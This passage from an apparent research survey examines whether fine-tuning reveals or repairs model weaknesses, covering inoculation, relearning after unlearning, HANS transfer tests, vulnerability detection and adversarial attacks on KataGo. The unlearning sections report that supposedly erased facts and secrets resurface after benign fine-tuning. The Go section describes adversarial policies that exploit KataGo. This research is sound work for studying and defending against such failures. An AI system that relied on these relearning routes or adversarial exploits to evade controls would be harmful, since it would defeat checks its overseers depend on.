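| GPT-2 | −0.50 |

The easier the rule was to extract relative to the shortcut, the fewer counterexamples the model needed before it followed the rule. For some pairs of rule and shortcut, the model followed the rule even when the training data contained no counterexamples to the shortcut.

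BERT and T5 also scored above 0.99 on all 20 rules when tested on each rule in isolation. They could therefore learn every rule, yet they still needed many counterexamples to adopt some of them. This is strong evidence against the premise that an available ability surfaces quickly. Slow recovery also has to be interpreted relative to the shortcut, because the ratio includes it. The same ability might surface quickly against an obscure shortcut and slowly against an obvious one such as word overlap.

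The correlations leave much unexplained, particularly for GPT-2, and Lovering and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that extractability is the cause. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) reports the same preference in models that learn from rewards, so it does not seem to be limited to training on labelled examples.

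### Suppressing an ability and timing its return

In a cleaner test, researchers take a model known to have an ability, train it until the ability disappears from its output, and then measure how quickly further training brings the ability back. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) call this further training reverse fine-tuning in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*.

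In the main experiment, researchers trained a small language model to count how often a given letter occurs in a string. They then fine-tuned it for 10,000 iterations to count only the letter b. In some versions of the fine-tuning data, every string had exactly one more b than a, so the model could count the a's as before and add one. Finally, they retrained it to count a's. As a control, they took a model that had learned to count b's but not a's and trained it to count a's in the same way.

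The suppressed ability came back within 100 to 1,000 iterations if b had been common in the original training, and in about 3,000 if it had been rare. The 3,000 figure can be interpreted only by comparison with the control, which needed 4,500 iterations and succeeded only with the larger of two learning rates. Suppressed abilities returned faster than a new one formed, but when b had been rare, they took only a third fewer iterations.

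Jain and colleagues also had evidence that didn't depend on speed. When b was rare in the original training and fine-tuning used a low learning rate, deleting 5 to 15 neurons improved the fine-tuned model's counting of a's again. Deleting neurons can hardly teach a model to count, so the machinery for counting a's must have survived fine-tuning under a small added component, which they call a wrapper.

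A repeat of the test used models that write short children's stories. Six of these models had learned to include plot twists and had then been through fine-tuning meant to remove the twists. Four of the six still put twists in 31% to 69% of their stories, which gave them a head start in recovering the behavior. The other two began at 12%, the same rate as a control model that had never trained on stories with twists.

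| Model | Before retraining | After 30 iterations | After 300 | After 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twists suppressed, higher learning rate | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Twists suppressed, lower learning rate | 12% | 44% | 81% | 81% |
| Never trained on twists | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

By 3,000 iterations the control had caught up, so testing only then would have shown no difference. The early figures are less precise than they look. Nearly all are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests about 16 stories per figure, so the gap between 44% and 31% would be only two stories. The training loss is better evidence, because the suppressed models' loss fell within 30 to 300 iterations to a level the control never reached.

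### When relearning is slower than learning

Speed can also mislead in the opposite direction. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) used an artificial grammar in which each symbol expands into a pair of lower-level symbols. Four levels of expansion produce a sequence of 16 symbols. In the main experiment, every symbol had six possible pairs. After training a network on the full grammar, they fine-tuned it on sequences that used only three of the six. This data omitted the rules for the other three pairs but never explicitly penalised them.

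The network soon stopped producing the deleted rules, but its internal representations took orders of magnitude more steps to change. Until then, it could still interpret a deleted rule earlier in a sequence and use it to predict what came next, and a probe could still recover the symbol behind the rule. This counts as an unused ability under the definitions used for failures.

They then took networks from different points in the fine-tuning, trained them on the full grammar again, and timed how long they took to recover the deleted rules. For comparison, they timed how long a network with random starting parameters took to learn the same rules.

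| Level of the rule | Relearning while the representations were intact | Relearning after the representations were lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | Slower than learning from scratch | Slower |
| 2 and 3 | Faster | Slower |
| 4 (highest) | Faster | Still faster |

For levels 2 to 4, speed works as a diagnostic as long as the representations are intact. But at every level, relearning slowed as the rule went unused for longer, and this slowing began while the probe was still almost perfectly accurate. Luo and colleagues explain that fine-tuning keeps making the deleted rules less probable, and relearning has to reverse the whole decline. The two-feature classifier behaves similarly. If its shortcut weight starts at 4 instead of 2, a classifier with full access to the true feature needs an accumulated update of 2, the same as a classifier without access needed when the weight started at 2.

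The lowest level most clearly contradicts the premise that a model quickly recovers abilities it still has. A new network learns the rules at that level in very few steps, while the fine-tuned network takes longer, even though it still represents them, because it has to overcome a habit. These relearning times come from a single run, so the exact step counts deserve little weight.

A second experiment gave a similar result with real text. Luo and colleagues trained a model on English and French and then fine-tuned it on English alone. The model stopped writing French well before step 100, but until about step 100, putting French back into the training data restored it immediately. After that, the model relearned French much less readily. Two small open models for writing code, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, showed the same gap between losing a behavior and losing the ability to recover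 it quickly, but only in limited cases.

All of these models had displayed the ability before losing it. A model that fails on swapped subjects and objects may never have labelled them correctly, in which case any ability it has was never suppressed. The experiments show that hidden abilities can return quickly or slowly, but not how quickly an ability surfaces when the model has never used it for the task.

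### Relearning after unlearning

Machine unlearning provides more cases in which the model's history is known. It aims to remove particular content, such as private facts, from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. Researchers often test whether further fine-tuning brings the content back.

In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) took a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model that had learned the answers to a collection of questions about 200 invented authors, and made it unlearn ten of them. They then tried to restore the ten authors' full names with two kinds of harmless data. The first contained questions about other facts, such as where the same ten authors were born, and the second contained questions about the full names of different authors, worded almost identically to the test questions.

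Training on examples with sentence structure similar to the forgotten data restored the names more effectively than training on questions about the same authors, under all three unlearning methods. In one setting, after 50 steps of training the model to do worse on the forgotten answers, the structurally similar examples brought names back within a few updates, while the questions about the same authors brought back none. This is surprising because only those questions contain the missing names. Yoon and colleagues conclude that similar sentence structure matters more than a shared topic.

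For diagnosing failures, it is more useful to know that the fine-tuning data could not have taught the model the names, since the data didn't contain them and nobody could guess them. The model must have retained them, whether recovery took five steps or five hundred.

An earlier benchmark had found that training on data about the same topic produced the most recovery. Yoon and colleagues traced part of that result to how the benchmark measured recovery. It trained for one pass through each dataset, so larger datasets gave the model more updates. Recovery also rose and fell during training. When they trained on every dataset for the same number of steps and compared the best result from each, most of the advantage disappeared. In a test about the Harry Potter books, even the placeholder text "Lorem ipsum" restored about as much as passages on the subject. The objection to comparing unequal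 numbers of updates is sound, but some of the similarity may be noise, because choosing the best step favours chance peaks.

In much smaller networks, researchers can see what the training changes. Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, trained two-layer networks to recognise whether any of several clauses was true. A clause is a condition such as "x₆, x₁₅, x₁₁ and x₁₀ are all on", and the weights show directly which clauses a network encodes. The researchers used three methods to erase one clause. Gradient ascent trains the network to do worse on the clause. The task-vector method works out how extra training on the clause would change the weights, then applies the opposite change. Distillation trains a second network to imitate the first on data without the clause.

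The table gives the median number of passes through the fine-tuning data, up to a limit of 60, before the network recognised the erased clause 80% of the time.

| Erasure method | Fine-tuned on the erased clause | Fine-tuned on all clauses | Fine-tuned on the other clauses only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 7 | 9 | 37 (54% of runs never recovered) |
| Task vector | 10 | 10 | 14 (17% never recovered) |
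| Distillation | 17 | Never | Never |

Gradient ascent and the task vector left the original encoding almost unchanged, while the distilled network had an entirely different one, so it serves as a control that lacks the clause. When fine-tuned on the clause, the distilled network learned it in 17 passes, only about twice as many as the networks that had kept the encoding. A small amount of fine-tuning can therefore teach a network an ability it lacks, if the ability is simple enough and the examples concentrate on it.

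Fine-tuning on the other clauses separated the cases much better, since it often revived the clause where the encoding had survived but never in the distilled network. Kodama and colleagues also found that during recovery the weights retraced the path of the erasure almost exactly, which a random disturbance would be very unlikely to produce. Whether this happens in large language models is not yet known.

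A model's failure to recover a behavior is weaker evidence that the behavior was removed when the training data are unrelated to it. Rupa and Andy (2026), in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, trained a small network to recite a secret sentence, then edited the network so that it stopped. After fifty steps of training on background text, the probability of the secret was still below 0.3%. Training on the secret itself raised the probability back above 90% in one to three steps, depending on which part of the network they had edited.

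Relearning the secret in one to three steps does not prove that it was still in the network. The unedited network, which could already recite the secret, took two steps by the same measure, so the measure cannot distinguish one step from three. Rupa and Andy test a network with random starting parameters on the background text, but they don't include one in their table of direct relearning, so the table doesn't show how fast a network would learn the secret for the first time. Their probe could still distinguish memorised text from other text after the edits, which is better evidence than the step count that the secret remained.

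### Learning rate, choice of examples and model size

Recovery speed also depends on choices unrelated to why the model failed. The most obvious is the learning rate, η, which affects both how quickly a rule is suppressed and how much longer its representation lasts. In Luo and colleagues' experiments, the number of steps needed to suppress a rule was proportional to 1/η, and the number needed to lose its representation was proportional to 1/η². Over the tenfold range they tested, suppression took ten times as many steps at the lowest rate as at the highest, and losing the representation took a hundred times as many.

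The training method makes each update roughly the size of the learning rate, η. A parameter that the data consistently push in one direction moves about η·t in t steps, while one pushed in random directions moves only about η·√t because the updates mostly cancel. Suppression comes from consistent updates and drift in the representation comes from random ones, so suppression happens faster. A long run at a high learning rate can still cause enough drift to destroy features that a shorter run or a lower learning rate would preserve, so two researchers using the same examples could end up studying models with different abilities.

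The choice of examples also matters. Liu and colleagues drew theirs at random. Chen and Tanrikulu (2024), in *Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation*, compared random examples from Adversarial SQuAD with the most ambiguous ones, those on which a model's F1 score varied most during five passes of training. Their model, a small version of ELECTRA, began with an F1 of 86.3% on SQuAD and 71.0% on Adversarial SQuAD. The table gives their results as R, the share of that gap closed, and D, the loss on the original test.

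| Examples used for fine-tuning | Adversarial F1 afterwards | R | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 at random | 81.3% | 67% | 2.1 points |
| 700 at random from those with a real distractor | 82.1% | 73% | 3.0 points |
| 500 most ambiguous | 83.4% | 81% | 2.7 points |

The 500 ambiguous examples closed more of the gap than 700 random ones, even though the original model was the same. They also lowered performance slightly more on SQuAD, and reduced the score on a separate trivia test by 2.9 points, compared with 1.8 for the random examples. The method used more adversarial data than the 500 examples suggest, because Chen and Tanrikulu first had to train a model on the adversarial data to identify the ambiguous ones. Recovery speeds measured in examples are comparable between studies only if the studies choose their examples in the same way.

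There is less evidence about model size. In Luo and colleagues' grammar, networks with fewer layers learned the higher levels later, and a one-layer network did not master the full grammar within a million steps. Widening a two-layer network until it had about as many parameters as the four-layer one barely helped. Whether a dose is small therefore depends on a network's shape as well as its size, so a control needs the same architecture as the model under test. The output layer might matter too. T5 needed more counterexamples than the other pretrained models in Lovering and colleagues' grammar experiments, and the researchers suspect this was because they had replaced its usual text output with a classification layer.

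### Recovery with no examples

An instruction gives the model no new training examples, so if it restores the right behaviour, the model already had the ability. Tsui's experiment with the word "Wait" is an example.

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior*, used an instruction to explain why a newer model did worse than an older one. They had language models rate 49 chatbots on conversations about loneliness, grief and similar troubles. On a scale from 1 to 10, GPT-5 scored 2.44 points lower than GPT-4.1 for knowing when not to give advice. Telling GPT-5 to listen rather than solve the problem raised its rating by 3.46 points, above GPT-4.1's usual level. Huang and colleagues conclude that the ability was suppressed in GPT-5 rather than lost.

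The result shows that GPT-5 can hold back advice. It is weaker evidence that GPT-5 can tell when advice is unwelcome, because the instruction already provides that information. Challenge examples that all have one label have the same problem. A fairer test would give the same instruction in conversations where some people want advice and others don't, and check whether the model treats them differently.

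Little can be concluded from the failure of one instruction. The number of counterexamples a model needs in fine-tuning also does not translate easily into a number of examples in a prompt. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023) notes that extending extractability to learning from a prompt is not straightforward.

### Controls that make a speed interpretable

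The number of training steps or examples a model needs to recover an ability is informative only when compared with other numbers obtained in the same way. The most important comparison is with a model of the same architecture that never had the ability. If that model acquires the ability as quickly as the model under test, the training may simply have taught it to both.

| Control | Explanation it tests |
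|---|---|
| A model that never had the ability, given the same dose | The dose is large enough to teach the ability |
| A model that already has the ability, given the same dose | The measurement is too coarse to show a difference |
| Training on the true feature without the shortcut | The ability is learnable, but an obvious shortcut hides it |
| Similar or unrelated data that cannot teach the ability | The model kept the ability and needs only a nudge to use it |
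| Balanced labels, with the original score recorded throughout | The model has reversed a shortcut or changed its preferred label |
| The same number of updates at several learning rates | The speed reflects the training settings |

Some controls give stronger evidence than others. If a model recovers after training on data that cannot contain the answer, that is strong evidence of an unused ability, regardless of speed. Recovering much faster than a model that never had the ability is also good evidence, provided that both start from the same score and the researcher measures them early and often. Slow recovery is the hardest result to interpret. It could come from a missing ability, an obvious shortcut or a long period of suppression, and only a missing ability would justify calling the model incapable. Training on the feature alone, or using a probe, can help distinguish these causes.

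For a large language model, the first control is usually infeasible because it would mean repeating the original training without the relevant data. A more practical substitute is to invent a rule of similar difficulty that no model can have seen in training, fine-tune the same model on it with the same number of examples, and compare the two curves. The invented authors provide this comparison for facts. For an ability such as handling negation, it is hard to show that the invented rule is equally difficult, and a mismatch would distort the comparison as badly as a poorly chosen learning rate.

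## Whether the repair covers the phenomenon or only the dataset

A model can improve on the numerical stress test without comparing any numbers, so gains on held-out challenge examples may not mean that it has learned the phenomenon. To check, researchers repair a model with one kind of example and test it on another. How much a success shows depends on how different the two kinds are.

### Three distances between repair and test

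Suppose a researcher fine-tunes a model on pairs such as "the lawyer saw the actor" and "the actor saw the lawyer". The test pairs can differ from these by a little or a lot.

| Distance | Example of a test pair | What a success rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Same templates | "The judge thanked the doctor" / "The doctor thanked the judge" | The model memorised individual pairs |
| Same phenomenon in a new form | "After a long delay, the committee praised the new director" / "After a long delay, the new director praised the committee" | The model relies on the length or wording of the templates |
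| Related phenomenon | "The judge behind the manager saw the doctors" / "The doctors saw the manager" | The model learned a rule about swapped nouns only |

A random split of a template-made dataset tests a model only on examples very similar to those it was trained on. Liu and colleagues split their challenge datasets at random, so their recovery figures cannot show whether a model would handle the same phenomenon in another form.

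### Retraining with some constructions withheld

"Right for the Wrong Reasons: Diagnosing Syntactic Heuristics in Natural Language Inference", which introduced HANS, reports tests of the repair on examples both similar to and different from the added training data. The first test added 30,000 new pairs to MultiNLI's training data, made from the same 30 templates as HANS but sharing no pairs with it. BERT then scored 100% on HANS, rounded to the nearest point, and lost no accuracy on MultiNLI. This result shows only that BERT could learn the templates.

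They then repeated the training five times, each time leaving out six of the 30 kinds of pair and testing BERT on those six. The table compares these scores with BERT's scores after training on MultiNLI alone.

| Construction withheld | Non-entailed pairs, before → after | Entailed pairs, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrase ("the judge behind the manager") | 25% → 97% | 100% → 100% |
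| Relative clause ("the banker who the tourists saw") | 18% → 84% | 99% → 100% |
| Adverb ("probably", "certainly") | 8% → 84% | 100% → 96% |
| Opening clause ("unless the senators ran", "because the banker ran") | 50% → 100% | 100% → 3% |
| Passive ("the senators were helped by the managers") | 0% → 0% | 100% → 0% |

The top three rows are good evidence of transfer, because BERT improved on pairs where the shortcut fails and stayed accurate where it works. In the fourth row, BERT rejected nearly every hypothesis taken from an opening clause, including those that "because" makes true. This row would have looked even better than the others if the researchers had tested only non-entailed pairs.

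The passives failed for a different reason. The researchers withheld the two kinds of passive in separate runs, so one kind always stayed in the training data. BERT seems to have learned a new shortcut from the repair data, giving every passive premise the label of the kind it had seen.

A separate test used comparative sentences such as "the cat is not more nasty than the dog", which do not appear in HANS. Retraining on all 30 kinds raised BERT's accuracy on short non-entailed comparatives from 28% to 73%, but on long ones only from 26% to 33%. The researchers suspect this is because most HANS sentences are short.

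### Repairing several constructions with one

*Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics* (Min, McCoy and colleagues, 2020) tested two explanations of BERT's failure on HANS. The Missed Connection Hypothesis is that BERT represents sentence structure but has not learned to use it for inference, because MultiNLI has too few examples showing that structure matters. If so, a few examples of one construction should improve performance on others too. The Representational Inadequacy Hypothesis is that BERT lacks some of the structural information, so it would need many examples of each construction, and training on one would help little with the others. Min and colleagues allow that each hypothesis could be true of different constructions.

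Researchers swapped the subject and object in sentences from MultiNLI. For example, they paired "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" with "16 El Grecos contain this small collection" and labelled the pair non-entailment. They added 101, 405 or 1,215 of these pairs to MultiNLI and trained BERT on each mixture 15 times. Accuracy on MultiNLI stayed at 84%.

On HANS pairs where word overlap gives the wrong label, accuracy rose from 28% without the extra pairs to 46%, 71% and 73% with them. (The comparatives' figures of 28% and 73% match these by coincidence.) When the subject and object were swapped, BERT's accuracy rose from 19% to 53% with 101 extra pairs and to 100% with 405. The HANS sentences have different vocabulary and simpler structure than the training pairs, so HANS tests the same phenomenon in a new form.

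BERT also improved on constructions that were not in the added pairs, but it became less accurate on entailed pairs, so part of the gain must come from answering "non-entailment" more often. Averaging the accuracies on the two labels removes that effect. The table compares training on MultiNLI alone with training on MultiNLI plus 1,215 swapped pairs.

| HANS pairs | Non-entailed | Entailed | Average of the two |
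|---|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrases | 41% → 89% | 100% → 86% | 70.5% → 87.5% |
| Relative clauses | 33% → 83% | 99% → 89% | 66% → 86% |
| Conjunctions ("the presidents and the tourists") | 45% → 81% | 83% → 66% | 64% → 73.5% |
| Passives | 1% → 13% | 100% → 67% | 50.5% → 40% |
| All subsequence pairs | 5% → 23% | 99% → 85% | 52% → 54% |
| All constituent pairs | 13% → 18% | 99% → 97% | 56% → 57.5% |

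For prepositional phrases and relative clauses, the averages support the Missed Connection Hypothesis well. A rule about swapped nouns would not help with "the judge behind the manager", and a general preference for "non-entailment" would have lowered the score on entailment pairs as much as it raised the score on non-entailment pairs. But BERT showed hardly any net improvement on the subsequence and constituent pairs, and on passives it ended up below the 50% it would score by guessing.

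Min and colleagues suggest that passives may be a case of representational inadequacy, where BERT would need many more examples. The earlier retraining is consistent with this, since BERT mastered passives when its training data contained roughly 1,000 of each kind. But the result would also be consistent with BERT already having the ability and applying it only after seeing passives in the new task.

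The result depended heavily on how Min and colleagues built the pairs. In another version, they kept each original premise and swapped the nouns only in its hypothesis, so the two sentences usually had different words. With 1,215 of these pairs, accuracy reached only 44%. Adding passive sentences gave about 1% accuracy on non-entailed passives, compared with 13% from adding swapped sentences. Sentences with shuffled words and random labels did not help, so disrupting word order was not enough by itself. A researcher who had tried only one of the weaker versions might have concluded that BERT lacked the ability.

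### Negation with unfamiliar words

*Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment* (Geiger, Richardson and Potts, 2020) studies a phenomenon with an exact rule. "The children are holding flowers" entails "the children are holding plants", because flowers are plants. Adding "not" to both sentences reverses the entailment, so "not holding plants" entails "not holding flowers".

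One test set contains 2,678 pairs of sentences that differ in a single noun, which is more general in one sentence than in the other. Of these pairs, 1,202 contain "not". After training on SNLI, BERT scored 94.4% on the pairs without negation and 2.2% on the pairs with it. It evidently labeled the pairs by how the nouns were related and ignored the "not". SNLI has only 38 pairs with a negation in both sentences, but adding MultiNLI, which has about 18,000, barely changed the result. Those 18,000 pairs may still include few in which negation reverses an entailment.

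Geiger and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on some of the negated pairs and tested them on others that shared no substituted words with the first set. BERT reached 90.0% on the test pairs and kept 90.5% on SNLI, down from 90.8%. ESIM reached 96.2%, but its SNLI accuracy fell from 87.9% to 56.9%. Memorised word pairs could not produce these scores. BERT's information about how words are related came from pretraining, since it scored only 62.3% with random starting parameters.

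Even so, they call this behavioural evidence weak. One reason for caution is that every fine-tuning pair contained "not", so a model that had learned to reverse the relation between the words in every sentence, with or without negation, would pass the same test. Retesting BERT on the pairs without negation would show whether it had learned to do this.

Geiger and colleagues also looked for the rule inside BERT. If BERT stores the relation between two words at some internal location, copying the activity there from one pair into another should reverse the answer when the two relations differ and leave it unchanged when they match. They made about seven million such swaps at the most promising location and found groups of 98, 63, 47 and 37 pairs within which every swap had the predicted effect. If the swaps had random effects, a group of more than 20 would almost never occur. The largest group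 covers under 4% of the pairs, which is consistent with the word "partially" in the paper's title.

### One phenomenon, two verdicts

In *Diversify Your Datasets*, Rozen, Shwartz and colleagues (2019) argue that inoculation by fine-tuning may only show that a model has learned the dataset. They tested BERT on number comparisons. For example, "There are 3 apples on the table" entails "There are more than ...". They turned 30 MultiNLI sentences into templates, had crowdworkers reword parts of each, and filled in the numbers at random. BERT trained on MultiNLI alone labelled 39.8% of the resulting sentence pairs correctly.

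Two ways of dividing the data led to opposite diagnoses.

| | Split by sentence template | Split by number range |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers in training | 2 to 999 | 30 to 49 |
| Numbers in the test | 2 to 999 | 60 to 79, or 200 to 299 |
| Templates in training and test | Different | The same |
| Result | BERT appears to succeed after 10,000 examples | Below 70% after 20,000 examples, with no further improvement |
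| Diagnosis | Blind spot in MultiNLI | Inherent weakness of the model |

Splitting by template tests whether BERT can apply what it has learned to new sentences. The training and test sets use the same numbers, so BERT passes this test without having to compare numbers that it has not compared in training. Splitting by range tests whether it can make those new comparisons.

Rozen and colleagues suggest that BERT mostly memorised which of two specific numbers is larger. This is plausible for the narrow range, because the numbers from 30 to 49 form only 400 ordered pairs, so 20,000 examples would show each pair about 50 times. Memorising pairs cannot explain the success on the wide range, where there are almost a million ordered pairs and 10,000 examples cover at most about 1% of them. BERT must have learned something more general there. It would have seen each number about 20 times, so it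 may have learned roughly where each one comes in the order.

The term "inherent weakness" is therefore too strong. Training on only 400 pairs encourages memorising, so the narrow repair data may have had its own gap in coverage. A better test would be to train BERT on numbers from the whole range except for a few, then have it compare those few.

Dative sentences showed the opposite pattern. Here BERT had to recognise that "I baked him a cake" entails "I baked a cake for him". What it learned carried over to new verbs, but training on short, simple sentences left it noticeably worse on long, complex ones. With numbers, changing sentence complexity made a difference of at most 3.2 points after 3,000 examples. A model can generalise well over words and badly over structure, or the reverse, so a test of the "same phenomenon in a new form" supports a diagnosis only if the researcher says what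 changed.

### Relearned arithmetic or relearned answers

Single-digit addition is small enough to test completely. Marques, Cesar and colleagues (2026), in *Technical Manual for Toolkit for Confidence-Corpus Consistency, Corpus Absorption and Rule Learning*, set out a protocol, without results, that uses all 81 sums from 1 + 1 to 9 + 9:

1. Fine-tune a small language model on the correct answers to all 81.
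2. Fine-tune it on a fixed wrong answer for each sum.
3. Retrain it on the correct answers to 57 of the sums.
4. Test it on the other 24.

On their reading, a model that recovers only the 57 sums has relearned those answers, while one that also recovers the other 24 has relearned arithmetic. The first inference is sound, but the second is doubtful because the model learned the correct answers to the 24 sums in step 1. Retraining on the 57 might revive those memories too, much as training on other authors' names revived the names that a model had supposedly unlearned. Ignoring the order of the numbers would also be enough to answer many of the 24. With a random split, about 15 of them would have their mirror image among the 57, so a model that had relearned 5 + 3 could answer 3 + 5.

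A later part of the protocol avoids both problems. The model learns a new rule from the 57 sums: add 18 to the correct answer if the first number is at least as large as the second, and 9 otherwise. For example, the answer to 5 + 3 becomes 26 and that to 3 + 5 becomes 17. The model has never seen the new answers to the other 24 sums, and copying the answer from a sum's mirror image gives the wrong result. A control model learns the same answers shuffled among the sums, which shows how many correct answers come from chance.

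With only 24 sums, the test can give only a rough estimate of a model's accuracy. The 95% confidence interval for true accuracy runs from 86% to 100% if the model gets all 24 right, and from 29% to 71% if it gets 12 right.

### Finding flaws in computer code

In 2026 two groups tested whether fine-tuning teaches language models to recognise vulnerabilities, which are software flaws that an attacker can exploit. The hardest test items pair a vulnerable piece of code with its nearly identical patched version.

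In *Calibration Without Comprehension*, Zibaeirad and Vieira (2026) fine-tuned three open models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, separately on five public collections of vulnerable code. They tested the resulting 15 models on 417 such pairs from Linux. None averaged above 50.4%, and guessing would give 50%.

| Version of Llama 3.1 | Vulnerable code identified | Patched code identified | Average |
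|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 31.2% | 68.2% | 49.7% |
| Fine-tuned on PrimeVul | 1.0% | 97.8% | 49.4% |
| Fine-tuned on VDISC | 90.4% | 7.3% | 48.9% |

One collection made the model call almost all code safe, and another, VDISC, made it call almost all code vulnerable. Neither made it better at telling safe code from vulnerable code. On a test with only vulnerable code, the VDISC version's score would have risen by 59 points.

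Zibaeirad and Vieira conclude that fine-tuning moved the threshold for reporting a flaw but left the underlying judgement unchanged, and the table supports this. They also say that a model's original bias dominates the effect of fine-tuning, but Llama's swings in both directions count against that.

Training did help models name the five types of flaw that VDISC labels. After fine-tuning on VDISC, they scored 27 to 33 percentage points higher at naming those types but no higher at naming others. The test included only 15 items of the five types, so the gain amounts to four or five more correct answers.

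The training data may explain the lack of transfer. Where the collections overlapped with the Linux benchmark, about 30% of their labels for the type of flaw were wrong. Labels also often covered a whole set of edited functions instead of the one that caused the problem. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that these collections don't work as a repair than that the models can't learn the task.

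In *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five models on vulnerable code paired with either its patch or unrelated safe code. With unrelated code, the models scored highly but raised many false alarms on patched versions and did worse after edits that didn't change what the program does. Training on written explanations as well as labels reduced these problems, but the models then missed more real flaws. A high score on unrelated code can come from recognising the kind of program where flaws are common.

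### Does fine-tuning itself prevent transfer?

Some researchers blame the training method for poor transfer. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the kind that inoculation uses, teaches a model to reproduce worked answers, whereas reinforcement learning (RL) rewards the model's own correct answers. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025) compares the two on an arithmetic card game and a navigation task. Fine-tuned models fitted the training data but did worse under changed conditions, even when the card-game data included a wider variety of attempts. The paper concludes that memorisation comes from the method rather than the data.

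*ExCyTIn-Bench* (2025) also found poor transfer in a preliminary test that fine-tuned GPT-4o models on 253 successful security investigations. Accuracy barely changed on the incidents used for training, but on two other incidents it fell from 29.3% to 24.1% and from 36.4% to 9.1%. The second drop could be from four correct answers out of eleven to one, so the size of the loss is very uncertain.

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, dispute that supervised fine-tuning itself is to blame for poor generalization. They trace much of the failure to training data that repeat the same instructions in every example, which leads a model to keep following those instructions when it is given different ones. Varying the instructions during training restored transfer to new instructions without lowering performance on the original task. When they also included step-by-step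 reasoning, fine-tuned models transferred to harder problems and matched or beat reinforcement learning on their benchmarks. Their result weakens any diagnosis based on a repair set with a single prompt format, since the format alone could prevent transfer.

Training with reinforcement learning also leaves it unclear whether a model has mastered a phenomenon. *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?* (2025) used it to train models on questions about what one character thinks another believes. The training questions had at most three levels of nesting, but a model with 0.5 billion parameters improved from 23.8% to 85.8% on questions with four. This is transfer to a harder form of the same task, but such a high score from such a small model might also reflect a regularity in how the stories are built. *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory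 of Mind* (2025) concludes, by contrast, that this kind of training does not generalise.

A theoretical result from November 2026 helps to explain why fine-tuning transfers in some studies and not in others. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) analyses a simplified model in which a type of problem has K possible solution methods, and method k appears in a share pₖ of the training examples. Fine-tuning generalises to new problems if every method they require satisfies

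pₖ ≥ 1 / log K

The error rate then shrinks in proportion to 1/K³ as K grows. In the same simplified setting, reinforcement learning generalises regardless of which methods the new problems require. The condition for fine-tuning is hard to meet. With 1,000 methods and natural logarithms, a method must make up at least 14.5% of the training data, so at most six methods can qualify. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a rarer method might still transfer, though the theorem does not guarantee it.

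## Which weaknesses persist

A researcher who calls a weakness persistent needs to specify what changes it persisted through. A model may keep failing after fine-tuning on the failure, or it may stop failing in that way but fail on new inputs found by another search. The same weakness may also appear in another architecture or get worse in larger models. A weakness that disappears in one of these tests can still show up in another.

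| Change | What researchers do | What survival suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted repair | Train the model on examples of the failure and test it on more of the same kind | This kind of training does not easily fix the failure |
| Fresh adversary | Repair the model, then search it for failures again | The repair covered the known examples and left others |
| New architecture | Train a different kind of network in the same way | The cause lies in the data or the training method |
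| Larger or newer model | Give the same test to a series of models | Ordinary progress will not remove the weakness |

The board game Go offers the fullest evidence, because researchers have tried repairs, new attacks and a new architecture on a single weakness.

### A ring of stones that KataGo misjudges

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling all the empty points next to it, which are called its liberties. A group with few liberties is in danger of capture. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who will win, and a search then tries sequences of moves. The number of "visits" measures how much KataGo searches before each move. At 4,096 visits, it is much stronger than the best human players.

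Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo. It played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could query KataGo's network about any position but had no access to the parameters. The first attack led KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search and needed only 0.13% of KataGo's training compute. The researchers then forbade KataGo to pass while a pass could still change the result, and looked for another attack.

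The new search found the cyclic attack. The attacker gets KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small group, then closes in on the ring from outside. KataGo misjudges the ring and doesn't save it, so the attacker captures the whole ring at once. This attack won all 1,048 test games against KataGo without search, 95.7% of games at 4,096 visits and 72% at ten million. It also beat other strong Go programs that it had never trained against. The ban on early passing, which completely fixed the earlier failure, had no effect on this one.

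### Why amateurs can stop the attack

The attacker beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but it plays Go so badly that amateurs beat it. It wins by capturing a ring of KataGo's stones, and a person who sees that the ring is running out of liberties can rescue it in time. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) describes the attack as simple enough that people can easily teach a novice to defend against it.

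In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, KataGo's creator, David Wu, suggests a reason for the difference. An eye is an empty point inside a group, and a group with two real eyes is safe. As a rule of thumb, an eye is false if the opponent holds at least two of the four points diagonal to it. The rule works for ordinary groups but can fail for a group that loops back on itself. People also misapply the rule to these groups, but they usually grasp the exception quickly once someone explains it. Such groups are very rare in KataGo's training games, and Wu thinks the network extrapolates wrongly from ordinary ones.

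If Wu is right, the failure began as a data blind spot, and more examples of rings should repair it.

### Repair with hand-made positions

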